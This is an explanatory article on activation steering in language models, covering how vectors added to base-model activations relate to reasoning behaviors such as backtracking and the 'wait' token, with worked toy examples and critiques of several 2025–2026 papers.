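# Steering base-model activations to induce reasoning-model behavior

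## What thinking models add to base models, and how activation steering works

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. As the model generates text, researchers add a chosen vector to its activations, the numbers it computes internally. Since early 2025 they have used the technique to study reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer and score far higher on mathematics than the base models they were trained from. If a few added vectors can make a base model reason in much the same way, it must already have had a good part of the ability, and the extra training added something narrower.

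In the central experiments, the base model writes the text and the reasoning model determines when to steer it. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between the two models when the reasoning model had learned by trial and error, and 11% when it had learned by imitation. The October 2025 version reported a figure as high as 91%.

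### Two ways to make a thinking model

A base model is trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. A thinking model, also called a reasoning model, starts as a base model and gets further training that leads it to reason at length before answering. Developers do this further training in two main ways.

Reinforcement learning (RL) works on the model's own attempts. The model tries a problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and an update to the weights makes the successful attempts more probable. Nobody shows the model a worked solution. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this to its base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, with 16 attempts per question. Each attempt i receives a reward rᵢ, and the algorithm scores it against the other attempts at the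 same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This example leaves out DeepSeek's additional reward for correct formatting. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. If all 16 attempts fail, the rewards are identical and there is nothing to reinforce. This training raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

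In distillation, developers fine-tune a smaller model to predict a stronger thinking model's reasoning traces token by token, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from the training of DeepSeek-R1, the more readable successor to R1-Zero. About 600,000 of them were reasoning traces filtered for correct answers. According to the overview in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek found that its distilled models outperformed the small models it trained directly with RL.

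An RL-trained model therefore learns from text it could already produce, at least occasionally. Distillation instead trains a model on text from a teacher that may be far larger, and that text may include reasoning steps the student would never have produced on its own.

Nearly all the steering experiments use the same few models. The base models are Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models are built on both by distillation. For the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Open-Reasoner-Zero*) ran RL directly on Qwen2.5 base models, using about 129,000 problems and a reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 for anything else. Alibaba's Qwen team trained QwQ-32B with SFT on reasoning demonstrations, then RL.

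Qwen2.5-32B is the base for a model of each type, but the two models don't perform equally well. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B at 92.2% on MATH500, a standard set of competition-style problems, and the distilled model at 94.3%. On the harder AIME 2024, the scores are 48.1% and 72.6%. Any comparison of what the two training routes teach has to account for this performance gap, which is much larger on AIME.

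### The question in early 2025

Thinking models write differently from their predecessors. They break off with "Wait", recheck a sum, give up on an approach and start another. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, compared five distilled models with five ordinary ones on 100 tasks and counted 27.6 sentences per response against 14.4, with a larger share of backtracking and of expressed uncertainty. (Four of the five ordinary models had been through instruction training, so this is not a clean comparison with base models.)

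The DeepSeek paper offers some support both for the view that training created these habits and for the view that it brought out something already there. Guo and colleagues tracked the word "wait" through the training of R1-Zero and found it almost absent early on, occasional between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and frequent in bursts after step 8,000. They read this as the model developing new forms of reflection. But they also doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and longer responses leave more room for "wait", so the timing of the late spikes is hard to interpret. In an appendix, they add that the base model's pretraining data included a large amount of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. They say the base model could already generate plausible solutions, from which RL could select the good ones.

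The most direct early attempt to settle the matter came from Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They looked for four behaviors in the text that models produce:

- verification, or checking a result ("Let's verify this result by...")
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that has failed ("This approach won't work because...")
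- subgoal setting, or proposing an intermediate step to aim for
- backward chaining, or working from the desired result back to the inputs

They tested models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They gave two base models of about the same size identical RL training. Both started with similarly low accuracy, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached roughly 60% and Llama-3.2-3B reached 30%. Before RL, Qwen already showed all four behaviors much more often than Llama did.

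Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on a modest set of Countdown solutions that displayed the behaviors and repeated the same RL. Llama caught up with Qwen, and did just as well when every solution in the set ended in a wrong answer. Fine-tuning on empty reasoning, or on placeholder text of matching length, left it at 30 to 35%. So the benefit came from the pattern of reasoning, not from correct answers or extra length. The researchers concluded that RL can only amplify behaviors that already appear in a model's successful attempts, as one would expect from the formula above.

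This is good evidence that the behaviors a model starts with matter, but weaker evidence about what Llama was missing. Gandhi and colleagues used another language model to count behaviors in Llama's output, and a low count means that Llama rarely backtracks unprompted, not that it can't. A little fine-tuning fixed the problem, which is equally consistent with Llama learning a new ability easily and with it needing only a prompt to use one it already had. Counting can also miss checks that aren't put into words. Late in training in the same experiment, Qwen stopped stating its checks explicitly and just tried one combination after another until something worked.

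Later papers still use the four categories. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) uses them as a baseline for classifying reasoning, and *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) sorts reasoning steps by them, counting a step as backtracking only if it reverses course. The problem of the missing behaviors also remained open, and a later method, *SkillFactory*, addresses it by rearranging a model's own samples into training data for skills that the base model does not show.

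### Adding a vector to the residual stream

Steering offers a smaller nudge than fine-tuning, because it leaves every weight in the model alone.

All the models here are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vector has 1,536 entries. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

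To steer, researchers pick a layer and replace the residual-stream vector h with

h' = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets the strength. The later layers then process h' exactly as they would have processed h. A negative α subtracts the vector, which should suppress the behavior that a positive α encourages. The method depends on the behavior corresponding, at least roughly, to a single direction in this space. Nothing guarantees that in advance.

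The simpler way to find v is the difference of means. Collect activations from places where the behavior occurs and from places where it does not, average each group, and subtract:

v = (mean activation with the behavior) − (mean activation without it)

Here is an example with two dimensions instead of 1,536. Just before three instances of backtracking, the activations are (3, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3), which average to (4, 2). At three ordinary points in the text, they are (1, 2), (2, 1) and (0, 3), which average to (1, 2). The difference between the averages is v = (3, 0). The second coordinate varies within each group, but it is unrelated to backtracking and cancels out in the subtraction.

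Now take a new activation h = (1, 3) and suppose the model chooses between two next tokens. The score for "Wait" is twice the first coordinate, and the score for "So" is the second coordinate. That gives 2 against 3, or a 27% probability of "Wait" under the usual softmax conversion. Steering with α = 0.5 gives h' = (2.5, 3). The scores are now 5 and 3, and the probability of "Wait" is 88%. (In a real model several more layers would come between the steering and the scores.)

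Researchers often have no clean set of examples without the behavior, so they subtract the average over the whole dataset instead. This is mostly harmless because, if a fraction p of the examples show the behavior, it keeps the vector's direction and multiplies its length by 1 − p. In the example above, the vector becomes (1.5, 0). A more serious problem is that the vector can also include features that tend to occur with the behavior. If backtracking happens mainly late in long answers, the average difference will partly represent being late in a long answer, and subtracting averages cannot separate the two.

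The other way to find v is to train it. We freeze the model, choose some text it should produce, and start from an arbitrary v. We then compute the cross-entropy loss, which measures how improbable the text is under the steered model, and how that loss changes with each entry of v. We move v a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. In the toy case, with "Wait" as the chosen text and v starting at zero, the first step moves v in the direction (1.46, −0.73). Unlike the difference of means, this also pushes down the second coordinate, because making "So" less likely also makes "Wait" more likely. Training finds a v that makes the chosen text more likely, whether or not the model uses that direction when it backtracks unprompted.

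Trained vectors are usually the stronger tool, but their results need more careful interpretation. In the 2026 hybrid, Venhoff and colleagues trained vectors in the base model to predict the thinking model's next token. A vector has very few adjustable numbers compared with a model's billions of weights, so it can hold only a little information, but that information came from the thinking model's text.

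### Measuring how much steering recovers

Most of the results in this literature come as a single ratio, the gap recovered:

gap recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (thinking accuracy − base accuracy)

The hybrid is the base model with steering under the thinking model's direction. Zero means that steering did nothing for accuracy and 100% means that the hybrid matched the thinking model. Negative values mean that it did harm. The trouble is the denominator, as some invented scores show:

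| Base | Thinking | Hybrid | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| 40% | 80% | 69% | 72.5% |
| 78% | 80% | 79% | 50% |
| 78% | 80% | 78% | 0% |

In both halves of the table, the hybrid loses one point of accuracy, or five questions on a 500-question test. That loss barely matters when the gap is 40 points, but it erases the entire effect when the gap is 2 points. An accuracy near 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so even if the other two scores were exact, chance alone would move the last two rows by about 90 percentage points in either direction.

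Figures above 100% can occur for the same reason. Venhoff and colleagues report 107.4% for the smallest Open-Reasoner-Zero model on one set of mathematics problems, where the base model scored 28.8%, the thinking model 38.5% and the hybrid 39.2%, which is 0.7 points above the thinking model.

The ratio also doesn't show why an answer became correct. A base model can fail a problem because it reasons badly, but also because it rambles past the token limit or never states a final answer in the expected form. Steering that fixed only these length and format failures would still recover part of the gap.

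### Representing, doing and timing

The claim that a base model "already knows how to reason" can mean at least three things, and people regularly treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the base model represents a concept such as backtracking, meaning that its activations differ consistently between text where the writer changes course and text where the writer carries on. This would not be very surprising, because different words tend to follow in each case, and a model that predicts text well has to keep track of such things. But a model could recognize backtracking in text without being able to backtrack when it should.

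A stronger claim is that the base model can carry out the behavior when the vector is added, abandoning its current approach and trying another. Getting the model to print "Wait" doesn't show this, because the toy vector above produces that word by arithmetic, whatever comes next, and the model may then repeat the same algebra. To support the claim, researchers have to read what follows the word or show that the answers improve.

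The last claim is that the base model, without any steering, backtracks when its current line of reasoning is failing and continues when that line is sound. Steering experiments do not test this directly if a person or a second model picks the moments. Venhoff and colleagues call each kind of reasoning step a mechanism (the "how") and the rule for choosing among them a heuristic (the "when"), and their hybrid experiments take the heuristic from the thinking model by design. A high gap recovered therefore suggests that the base model could perform the steps once something else had chosen the moment. It does not show that timing was all the base model lacked, because the thinking model also chose which vector to apply and supplied the text used to produce the vectors.

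## Early 2025: directions for backtracking, uncertainty and example testing in thinking models

Early steering work on reasoning used models that already reasoned at length. Researchers wanted to know whether behaviors such as backtracking each have their own direction in the residual stream. Venhoff and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek's distilled models in the June 2025 paper that also compared sentence counts. Their workshop abstract covers 300 tasks and two models, while the current version of the paper covers 500 tasks and three models, built on Llama-8B, Qwen-14B and Qwen-1.5B.

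### From labeled text to vectors

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the tasks in ten categories: mathematical logic, spatial reasoning, verbal logic, pattern recognition, lateral thinking, causal reasoning, probabilistic thinking, systems thinking, creative problem solving and scientific reasoning. The distilled models answered them in at most 1,000 tokens each, which cuts long answers short, so the vectors come mostly from the early part of the reasoning. GPT-4o then split each response into passages and gave every passage one of six labels:

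- initializing: restating the task and giving first thoughts
- deduction: drawing a conclusion from the current approach
- adding knowledge: recalling a fact
- example testing: trying an example against the current approach
- uncertainty estimation: stating that it is unsure
- backtracking: changing the approach

Ordinary models initialize and deduce about as much as thinking models do, so Venhoff and colleagues steered only the other four.

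All the later steps depend on these labels, which are rough. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes missed a behavior or labeled one that wasn't there. In their sample, a riddle whose answer is "a map", the labeled version also contains three sentences that don't appear in the original response printed above it, including the only one labeled as uncertainty. GPT-4o may have made up these sentences, since it had to copy out the text while inserting the labels.

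The uncertainty label also covers only what the model writes about its own confidence. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1's stated confidence poorly predicted what it did next, since it would re-examine claims it had already checked.

For each label, Venhoff and colleagues averaged the activations at the token just before each passage with that label and over the passage, up to ten tokens. They then subtracted the average over the whole dataset and rescaled the result to the norm of the model's average activation. They included the preceding token because its activations determine what the model writes next. But the rest of the window contains the passage's own words, such as "Wait", so the backtracking vector mixes what causes the model to backtrack with the typical wording of backtracking.

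They also had to choose a layer. The direct way would be to add the vector at each layer in turn, just before a labeled passage, and see how far the next-token prediction moves. Attribution patching gives a cheaper estimate:

estimated change ≈ v · g

Here v is the candidate vector and g is the gradient, which describes how the output measure responds to a small change in each entry of the activation. With v = (3, 0) and g = (0.2, −0.5), the estimate is 0.6. One backward pass gives g for every layer. The estimates peaked in the middle layers: layer 12 in the Llama model for all four behaviors, layers 15 to 18 in the small Qwen model, and layers 24 and 29 in the larger one.

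The earliest Llama layers also scored high, but Venhoff and colleagues ruled them out because the vectors there closely resembled the embeddings of particular tokens, the vectors that represent them at the model's input. Steering at those layers would mostly make individual words more likely. Excluding them was a sensible precaution, though a vector in a middle layer can favor a single word too.

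### What steering changed

Across the distilled models, adding the vector for backtracking, uncertainty estimation or example testing raised the share of tokens with the matching label on 50 new tasks, and subtracting it lowered that share. This shows that each vector controls something GPT-4o labels as the behavior. Venhoff and colleagues measured how often the behaviors appeared, but not whether the answers improved.

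Their appendix has a full example for the "adding knowledge" vector in the Qwen-14B model. The task is to find the probability of getting exactly two hearts in three cards from a standard deck. There are 78 ways to choose two hearts from 13, 39 ways to choose the other card, and 22,100 possible hands, so the answer is 78 × 39 / 22,100, or about 13.8%. Counting the labeled passages in the three printed responses gives:

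| Response | Passages | Adding knowledge | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 21 | 5 | 24% |
| Vector added | 13 | 8 | 62% |
| Vector subtracted | 8 | 2 | 25% |

With the vector added, the model lists the four suits, explains what combinations are for, introduces the hypergeometric distribution and defines every symbol in its formula, but breaks off before reaching an answer. With the vector subtracted, it goes straight to a short plan but says that the deck has 27 non-hearts, which would make the probability 9.5%. The response with the vector added correctly works out that there are 39.

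Adding the vector did what its name suggests. Subtracting it mainly shortened the response and hardly changed the share of recalled facts. One example can't show how typical this is, but it does show that if we look only at changes in label frequencies, we can miss the error we'd care about most, in this case a wrong number in the solution.

Venhoff and colleagues also compared the directions for initializing, deduction, adding knowledge, uncertainty and backtracking, but not example testing. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Most pairs had low similarity, which fits the idea that the behaviors have separate directions. The exception was uncertainty and backtracking, which had a moderate positive similarity in both models they compared, so adding one of these vectors also pushes the model some way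 along the other.

They suggest that models often express doubt before they change approach. Later evidence that doesn't depend on labels for uncertainty also supports this link. *ReflCtrl* (2025) measured the entropy of next-token predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Across 50,456 pairs of consecutive reasoning steps from the distilled Llama model, entropy was significantly higher in steps just before a reflection step.

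### Features that respond near reasoning words

A difference of means needs labeled examples, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ...

The directions dᵢ are the features, b is a constant vector, and nearly all the strengths fᵢ are zero for any given token. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of the distilled Llama model. About 85 features are active at a time. (The 2026 conference version says that they account for 84.2% of the variance in the activations, whereas the August 2025 preprint says 68.5%. The steering results are the same in both.)

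That still leaves the problem of finding the features that have to do with reasoning. Galichin and colleagues compared R1's reasoning traces with reference solutions to the same problems and chose ten words typical of the traces, words that signal doubt, reflection or a new idea. They then scored each feature:

ReasonScore = (share of activation near the ten words) × H^0.7 − (share of activation elsewhere)

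"Near" means from two tokens before the word to three after it. Each share is the feature's average activation divided by the total for all features. H measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 if it responds only to "wait" to 1 if it responds equally to all ten. A feature that splits its response equally between two words has an H of 0.30, which multiplies the first term by 0.43.

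The 200 highest-scoring features went to manual inspection, and 46 passed as representing uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Galichin and colleagues steered with each of the 46 on MATH-500. Nine improved accuracy by at least half a point, 29 made little difference or cost up to two points, and eight cost up to four. They took the nine best, plus one that shortened the responses, and ran those on three benchmarks, MATH-500 again among them. Three of the features show the pattern, with accuracy taken from a majority vote over four answers:

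| Steering | MATH-500 | Tokens | AIME 2024 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 3,900 | 53.3% | 12,400 |
| Feature 4395 | 95.4% | 4,100 | 56.7% | 14,700 |
| Feature 16778 | 94.0% | 4,700 | 56.7% | 14,100 |
| Feature 61104 | 95.0% | 3,600 | 66.7% | 12,000 |

The abstract reports a gain of 2.2 points on reasoning benchmarks and reasoning traces 20.5% longer, but the two figures come from different features, 4395 and 16778. The largest gain, on AIME 2024, came from a feature that made the reasoning slightly shorter. That gain is also the least certain. The benchmark has 30 problems, and the number correct rose from 16 to 20. The baseline alone has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and this was the best result among ten features. I would put little weight on any of these improvements without a rerun on new problems.

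### Reasoning, or the words that go with it

A feature that responds near "wait" and "alternatively" may represent reconsideration or may just detect those words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues argue that SAEs have a built-in tendency to find features that detect words.

Ma and colleagues start from the penalty that keeps most strengths at zero. In a simplified SAE with perpendicular directions, the penalty shrinks each strength by a fixed amount and sets anything smaller than that to zero. Suppose reasoning text puts a strength of 1 on a single "wait" direction. The reasoning itself has the same total size, but it varies so much from case to case that it spreads over 100 directions, with about 0.1 on each. If the penalty removes 0.2, the "wait" strength falls to 0.8 and nearly all the others become zero. The SAE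 keeps 64% of the word signal's squared length and about 1% of the reasoning signal's. Real SAEs are messier, so Ma and colleagues offer this only as a motivation for testing features.

For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they chose the 100 features that best separated reasoning traces from general web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, depending on the combination. In the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained, 77 of the 100 features responded when the reasoning traces came from hard mathematics problems, and 59 when they came from general questions. These counts include effects as small as a fifth of a standard deviation. Only 46 and 25 features, respectively, showed a large effect.

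Some features did not respond to inserted tokens. For up to 20 of these in each setup, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the feature detected and tried to show that it wasn't reasoning. It wrote text that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning traces so that they no longer activated it. None of the 248 features passed this test, and many turned out to respond to openers such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of a worked problem.

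I think this seriously weakens the claim that a typical "reasoning feature" represents reasoning, but it doesn't settle whether Galichin's 46 features do. Ma and colleagues selected their candidates by a different rule, so they may not have tested the same features. ReasonScore penalizes features tied to a single word, but it also picks features by their closeness to a word list, so those features may respond to the words rather than to reasoning. The test was also strict, since Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. To interpret a score of zero, we would need to know how often a feature for something uncontroversial, such as French text, would pass the same test. Ma and colleagues also leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread over many features, or that single features mix reasoning with its wording.

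Their small steering test adds little. Amplifying each of three features in Gemma-3-12B, a different model, left AIME accuracy unchanged for one and lowered it for the other two. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, amplifying one feature cut accuracy from 37.9% to 13.6%, which shows that strong steering can do damage whatever the feature represents.

Researchers still disagree on how to interpret these features. As late as May 2026, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* cited ReasonScore as direct evidence that sparse features can reveal internal reasoning mechanisms.

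### The activations just before "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied activations at the token before "wait", where the word itself can't yet have influenced them. They trained a crosscoder, an SAE fitted to two models at once, on layer 15 of the distilled Llama model and its base. Each of the crosscoder's 32,768 features has one direction in each model, so researchers can see which features the models share.

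From the 500 reasoning traces that Venhoff and colleagues had released, they took the 193 that contained "wait" and cut each one off just before the word. For each feature, they used the gradient approximation from attribution patching to estimate how much setting the feature to zero would lower the probability of "wait". They kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

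When Troitskii and colleagues amplified the features that raise the probability of "wait", many quickly led the model to repeat "wait wait wait". The researchers' best guess is that these features simply contribute to producing the word. The features that lower its probability gave more varied results. In a problem about three primes that add up to 100, some made the model return to its first approach, repeatedly say it didn't know, or finish its answer. These results are a reason not to treat "wait" as a synonym for backtracking. *Oops, Wait* (2026) similarly reports that "wait" usually extends or reconsiders the reasoning before the model's confidence in its answer jumps, but tends to introduce a double check afterwards.

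These descriptions come from steering a single prompt. Troitskii and colleagues tested four of the features more widely, on 100 MATH500 problems where the unsteered model got 81 right. They steered only the first 100 tokens, because steering the whole response made the text worse. The three features from the "lowering" list gave 84, 81 and 79 correct answers, and the one from the "raising" list gave 61. All four lengthened the responses, by 21% to 45%, so steering can make a thinking model think for longer without making it more accurate.

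### Where the directions came from

Two of these studies also looked for their features in the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and their results support different conclusions. Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on the base model's activations on ordinary text, then continued training it on reasoning traces, on the distilled model, or on both. They counted a feature as present if the SAE contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. None of the 46 features was present in the base model on ordinary text, and 4% were present on reasoning traces. With both the distilled model and reasoning traces, 51% or 60% were present, depending on which was introduced first.

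Galichin and colleagues conclude that the features emerge only through reasoning training. But their method missed at least 40% of the features even where all of them should have appeared. Missed detections alone can't easily explain the gap between 4% and 60%, but rotation might, as they acknowledge. If distillation rotated a direction enough to lower the similarity to 0.6, the method would count it as absent from the base model. Troitskii and colleagues, by contrast, used a crosscoder and found that a significant number of the features that make "wait" more or less likely were common to both models, although they caution that this classification is imperfect.

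Neither comparison shows what adding a direction from the base model would do. The three studies steered only distilled models, which had already learned from R1's traces what tends to follow a "Wait". In such a model, a vector that only made the word more likely could still set off real reconsideration, because the model had learned to reconsider after it. Venhoff and colleagues also left open whether their findings would carry over to models trained with RL, such as QwQ. To find out what the base model contributes, researchers had to look for the direction there and compare its effects in the base and reasoning models, as *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* did in July 2025.

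## July 2025: a backtracking direction found in a base model

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues computed a backtracking vector from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a base model. Adding it to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a thinking model that DeepSeek built from that base, made the thinking model write "Wait" far more often. Adding the same vector to the base model had no such effect. So the base model's activations contain a direction that the thinking model can use to backtrack, though the base model doesn't seem to use it in the same way.

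### Reading one model's text with another

Ward and colleagues, who include Venhoff, started as Venhoff and colleagues did, with 300 prompts, the distilled model's answers and GPT-4o's labels for backtracking. They then made two changes.

The researchers ran the finished traces through both the base model and the distilled one. At this stage the base model only processes the existing text, without generating any, while the researchers record its residual stream at layer 10. "Base-derived" therefore describes only where the activations come from. The thinking model wrote the text, and GPT-4o labeled it.

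They also took the activations from before the backtracking sentence. The paper gives the window as roughly 13 to 8 tokens before that sentence begins, while a post by Ward and colleagues on the forum LessWrong gives it as five tokens starting 12 before. Either window usually covers the start of the previous sentence. In the invented passage "So the total comes to 42 apples in all three baskets. Wait, the second basket was empty," the window covers "So the total comes to".

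A transformer reads from left to right, so an activation at "the total" can't contain the "Wait" that comes later, but at most whatever already makes a "Wait" likely. The earlier window therefore keeps the wording of the backtracking passage out of the vector, unlike the window that Venhoff and colleagues used. A "Wait" from two sentences before can still affect the activation.

The vector is a difference of means:

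v = MeanAct(D₊) − MeanAct(D)

MeanAct(D) = average over traces i of [average over positions s in Sᵢ of A(pᵢ)[s]]

Here A(pᵢ)[s] is the layer-10 activation at position s of trace i, Sᵢ is the set of window positions in that trace, D is the whole dataset and D₊ is the part with backtracking. The averaging happens within each trace first, so a trace that backtracks thirty times has the same weight as one that backtracks once. The thinking model backtracks in fewer than 2% of its sentences, so the overall mean is close to the mean of ordinary text.

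Ward and colleagues chose the window by computing vectors from the thinking model at many offsets and steering the thinking model with each at several strengths. They kept the offset that worked best, which beat a window with no offset. They also tried all 32 layers, and both the base-derived vectors and the thinking model's own vectors had their strongest effect on the thinking model at around layer 10.

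### Four combinations

With two sources for the vector and two models to steer, there are four cases. The measure is the share of words in the output that are "wait" or "hmm":

| | Steering the thinking model | Steering the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Vector from the thinking model | large increase | no increase |
| Vector from the base model | comparable increase | no increase |

The two vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (an angle of 42 degrees). Layer-10 activations have 4,096 entries, and two random directions in a space that large usually have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so the overlap is not due to chance. The similarity would also just pass the 0.7 threshold that Galichin and colleagues used when they found none of their 46 features in the same base model on ordinary text.

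Still, we should expect some overlap, because one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, both processed identical text, and Troitskii and colleagues found that most crosscoder features for this pair are shared. To know whether 0.74 is high, we'd want the same number for an unrelated behavior, such as deduction. The steering result is better evidence, because a vector computed without using the thinking model's weights controls that model about as well as its own vector does.

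The lack of effect on the base model is harder to interpret. Ward and colleagues saw no effect at any steering strength they tried, but they had picked the window for its effect on the thinking model, and their scan over layers also measured effects on the thinking model. The base model might respond at another layer, or to a vector from another window.

### Random pushes and counted words

Any sufficiently hard push on a model's activations changes its output, and a thinking model might well react to a disturbance by writing "Wait". Ward and colleagues therefore steered the thinking model in five other ways:

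- adding the mean activation, which contains no information about backtracking
- adding random Gaussian noise
- self-amplification, which adds a scaled copy of each activation to itself and so makes it larger without turning it
- adding a vector for deduction
- adding a vector for initializing

The backtracking vector produced clearly more "Wait"s than any of these. The comparison with the deduction and initializing vectors is useful because they come from the same kind of labeled reasoning text. An uncertainty vector would have been a harder test, since Venhoff and colleagues had found that the uncertainty and backtracking vectors point partly in the same direction.

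Noise had some effect, which the paper calls nontrivial and the LessWrong post calls slight. In the examples Ward and colleagues looked at, the noisy outputs stayed coherent and backtracked more. They leave the reason open. The distilled model may have learned from R1's traces to recheck whenever something is wrong, and noise in its activations may trigger that behavior. If so, part of any steering vector's effect on "Wait" comes from disturbing the activations, regardless of what the vector represents. To show that what the vector represents matters, steering would then have to increase backtracking more than noise of the same size does, and a comparison with the unsteered model wouldn't be enough.

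All of this depends on counting words. To check the count, Ward and colleagues compared sentences containing "wait" with the sentences GPT-4o labeled as backtracking:

| Steering strength | "Wait" sentences that GPT-4o calls backtracking | Backtracking sentences that contain "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 65% |
| 4 | 63% | 67% |
| 8 | 48% | 68% |
| 12 | 48% | 63% |

At high strengths, then, GPT-4o classifies more than half of the "wait" sentences as something other than backtracking. If steering makes "wait" sentences ten times as common while precision falls from 63% to 48%, the ones that GPT-4o would also call backtracking become only about seven and a half times as common. A large effect remains large after this correction, but the word count exaggerates it.

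GPT-4o may also be too strict. When the researchers judged the sentences themselves, they counted about 83% of those with the keyword as real backtracking, and they noticed that GPT-4o sometimes labeled backtracking as uncertainty. The paper doesn't measure whether the extra backtracking improved the answers.

### What the vector represents

The dullest explanation would be that the vector simply contains the word "Wait". Ward and colleagues tested this with the logit lens, a method that skips the remaining layers and multiplies a vector directly by the unembedding matrix W_U, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for every token. They then averaged the scores of the relevant tokens:

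s(v) = mean of (W_U v)ₜ over all tokens t that contain "wait" or "but"

The two-dimensional vector (3, 0) from the first section's example would fail this test because it adds 6 to the score for "Wait". The base-derived vector at layer 10 has no significant positive score. Vectors from late layers do have one, but they steer less well. So the effective vector does not work by adding the word directly to the output.

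The logit lens only measures the vector's direct effect on the output, so this result doesn't establish Ward and colleagues' conclusion that the vector represents an abstract concept. After layer 10 the model has about 20 more layers, any of which could turn a signal that a doubt word is coming into the word itself. A vector that encoded only that signal would also pass the test. Averaging may also hide a boost to a handful of "Wait" tokens, because a filter for tokens containing "but", taken literally, also catches "button" and "distribution", and including those would shrink the average. This is probably a minor problem, since the score is sensitive enough to pick up the late-layer vectors.

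Ward and colleagues also used the vector as a probe. They subtracted the mean from the layer-10 activations and measured how far each one points along the vector:

projection = (h − mean of h) · v

The direction alone does not appear to trigger backtracking. If it did, the projection should be high just before a "Wait" and low elsewhere, but in one trace, about an ant walking along the edges of a cube, it is positive at tokens throughout the text. Backtracking also occurred where the direction was absent.

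The first observation is weaker evidence than it seems. Once the mean is subtracted, a typical direction will be positive on roughly half of all tokens. Backtracking is also rare, so even a good signal for it would mostly produce false alarms. If 2% of sentences backtrack, a signal that appears before 90% of them and 10% of other sentences would be followed by backtracking only about 16% of the time. Backtracking without the direction is stronger evidence that something else can start it.

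Ward and colleagues suggest that the model combines several signals, which would also explain why the vector works at moderate strengths and not at small ones. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) gives some support for this idea. It identifies one group of features that promotes hesitation words and another that it calls template features, and adds them to a version of a model that hardly ever produces hesitation words. The template features alone add 0.2 "wait" tokens per 1,000, and the hesitation features alone add 1.5. Together they add 8.2, almost five times the sum of their separate effects.

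Ward and colleagues looked into whether the direction represents something like "uncertainty," but the results were inconclusive. They aren't sure it represents any single concept.

### "Repurposed"

The paper's title claims that the base model had a representation for one purpose and fine-tuning gave it another. The authors suggest that the base model already represents some concept upstream of backtracking, but only the thinking model has learned to backtrack in response to it.

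There is good evidence that this one pair of models shares the representation. But nobody identified the direction's original purpose in the base model, so "repurposed" is a slight overstatement. The direction may have helped the base model predict changes of mind in ordinary text, but that is a guess.

The claim that the direction's use is new depends on the base model's failure to respond to steering. Besides the choice of layer and window, two other things could explain that failure. First, a base model asked to solve a problem tends to write something like a textbook solution, where "Wait" is an unlikely next word whatever the activations contain. Steering the base model in the middle of a thinking model's trace would test this explanation. Second, a base model might reconsider without using "wait" or "hmm", so counting those words would miss it.

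Taken at face value, though, the result counts against a popular summary of this research, that base models can already backtrack and only need a signal to start. Ward and colleagues gave the base model the signal and it carried on as before. Of the claims separated in the first section, this experiment supports the one about representing and gives a negative answer on doing. (A difference-of-means vector is a fairly blunt instrument, and the vectors that Venhoff and colleagues trained for the 2026 hybrid do change what base models write.)

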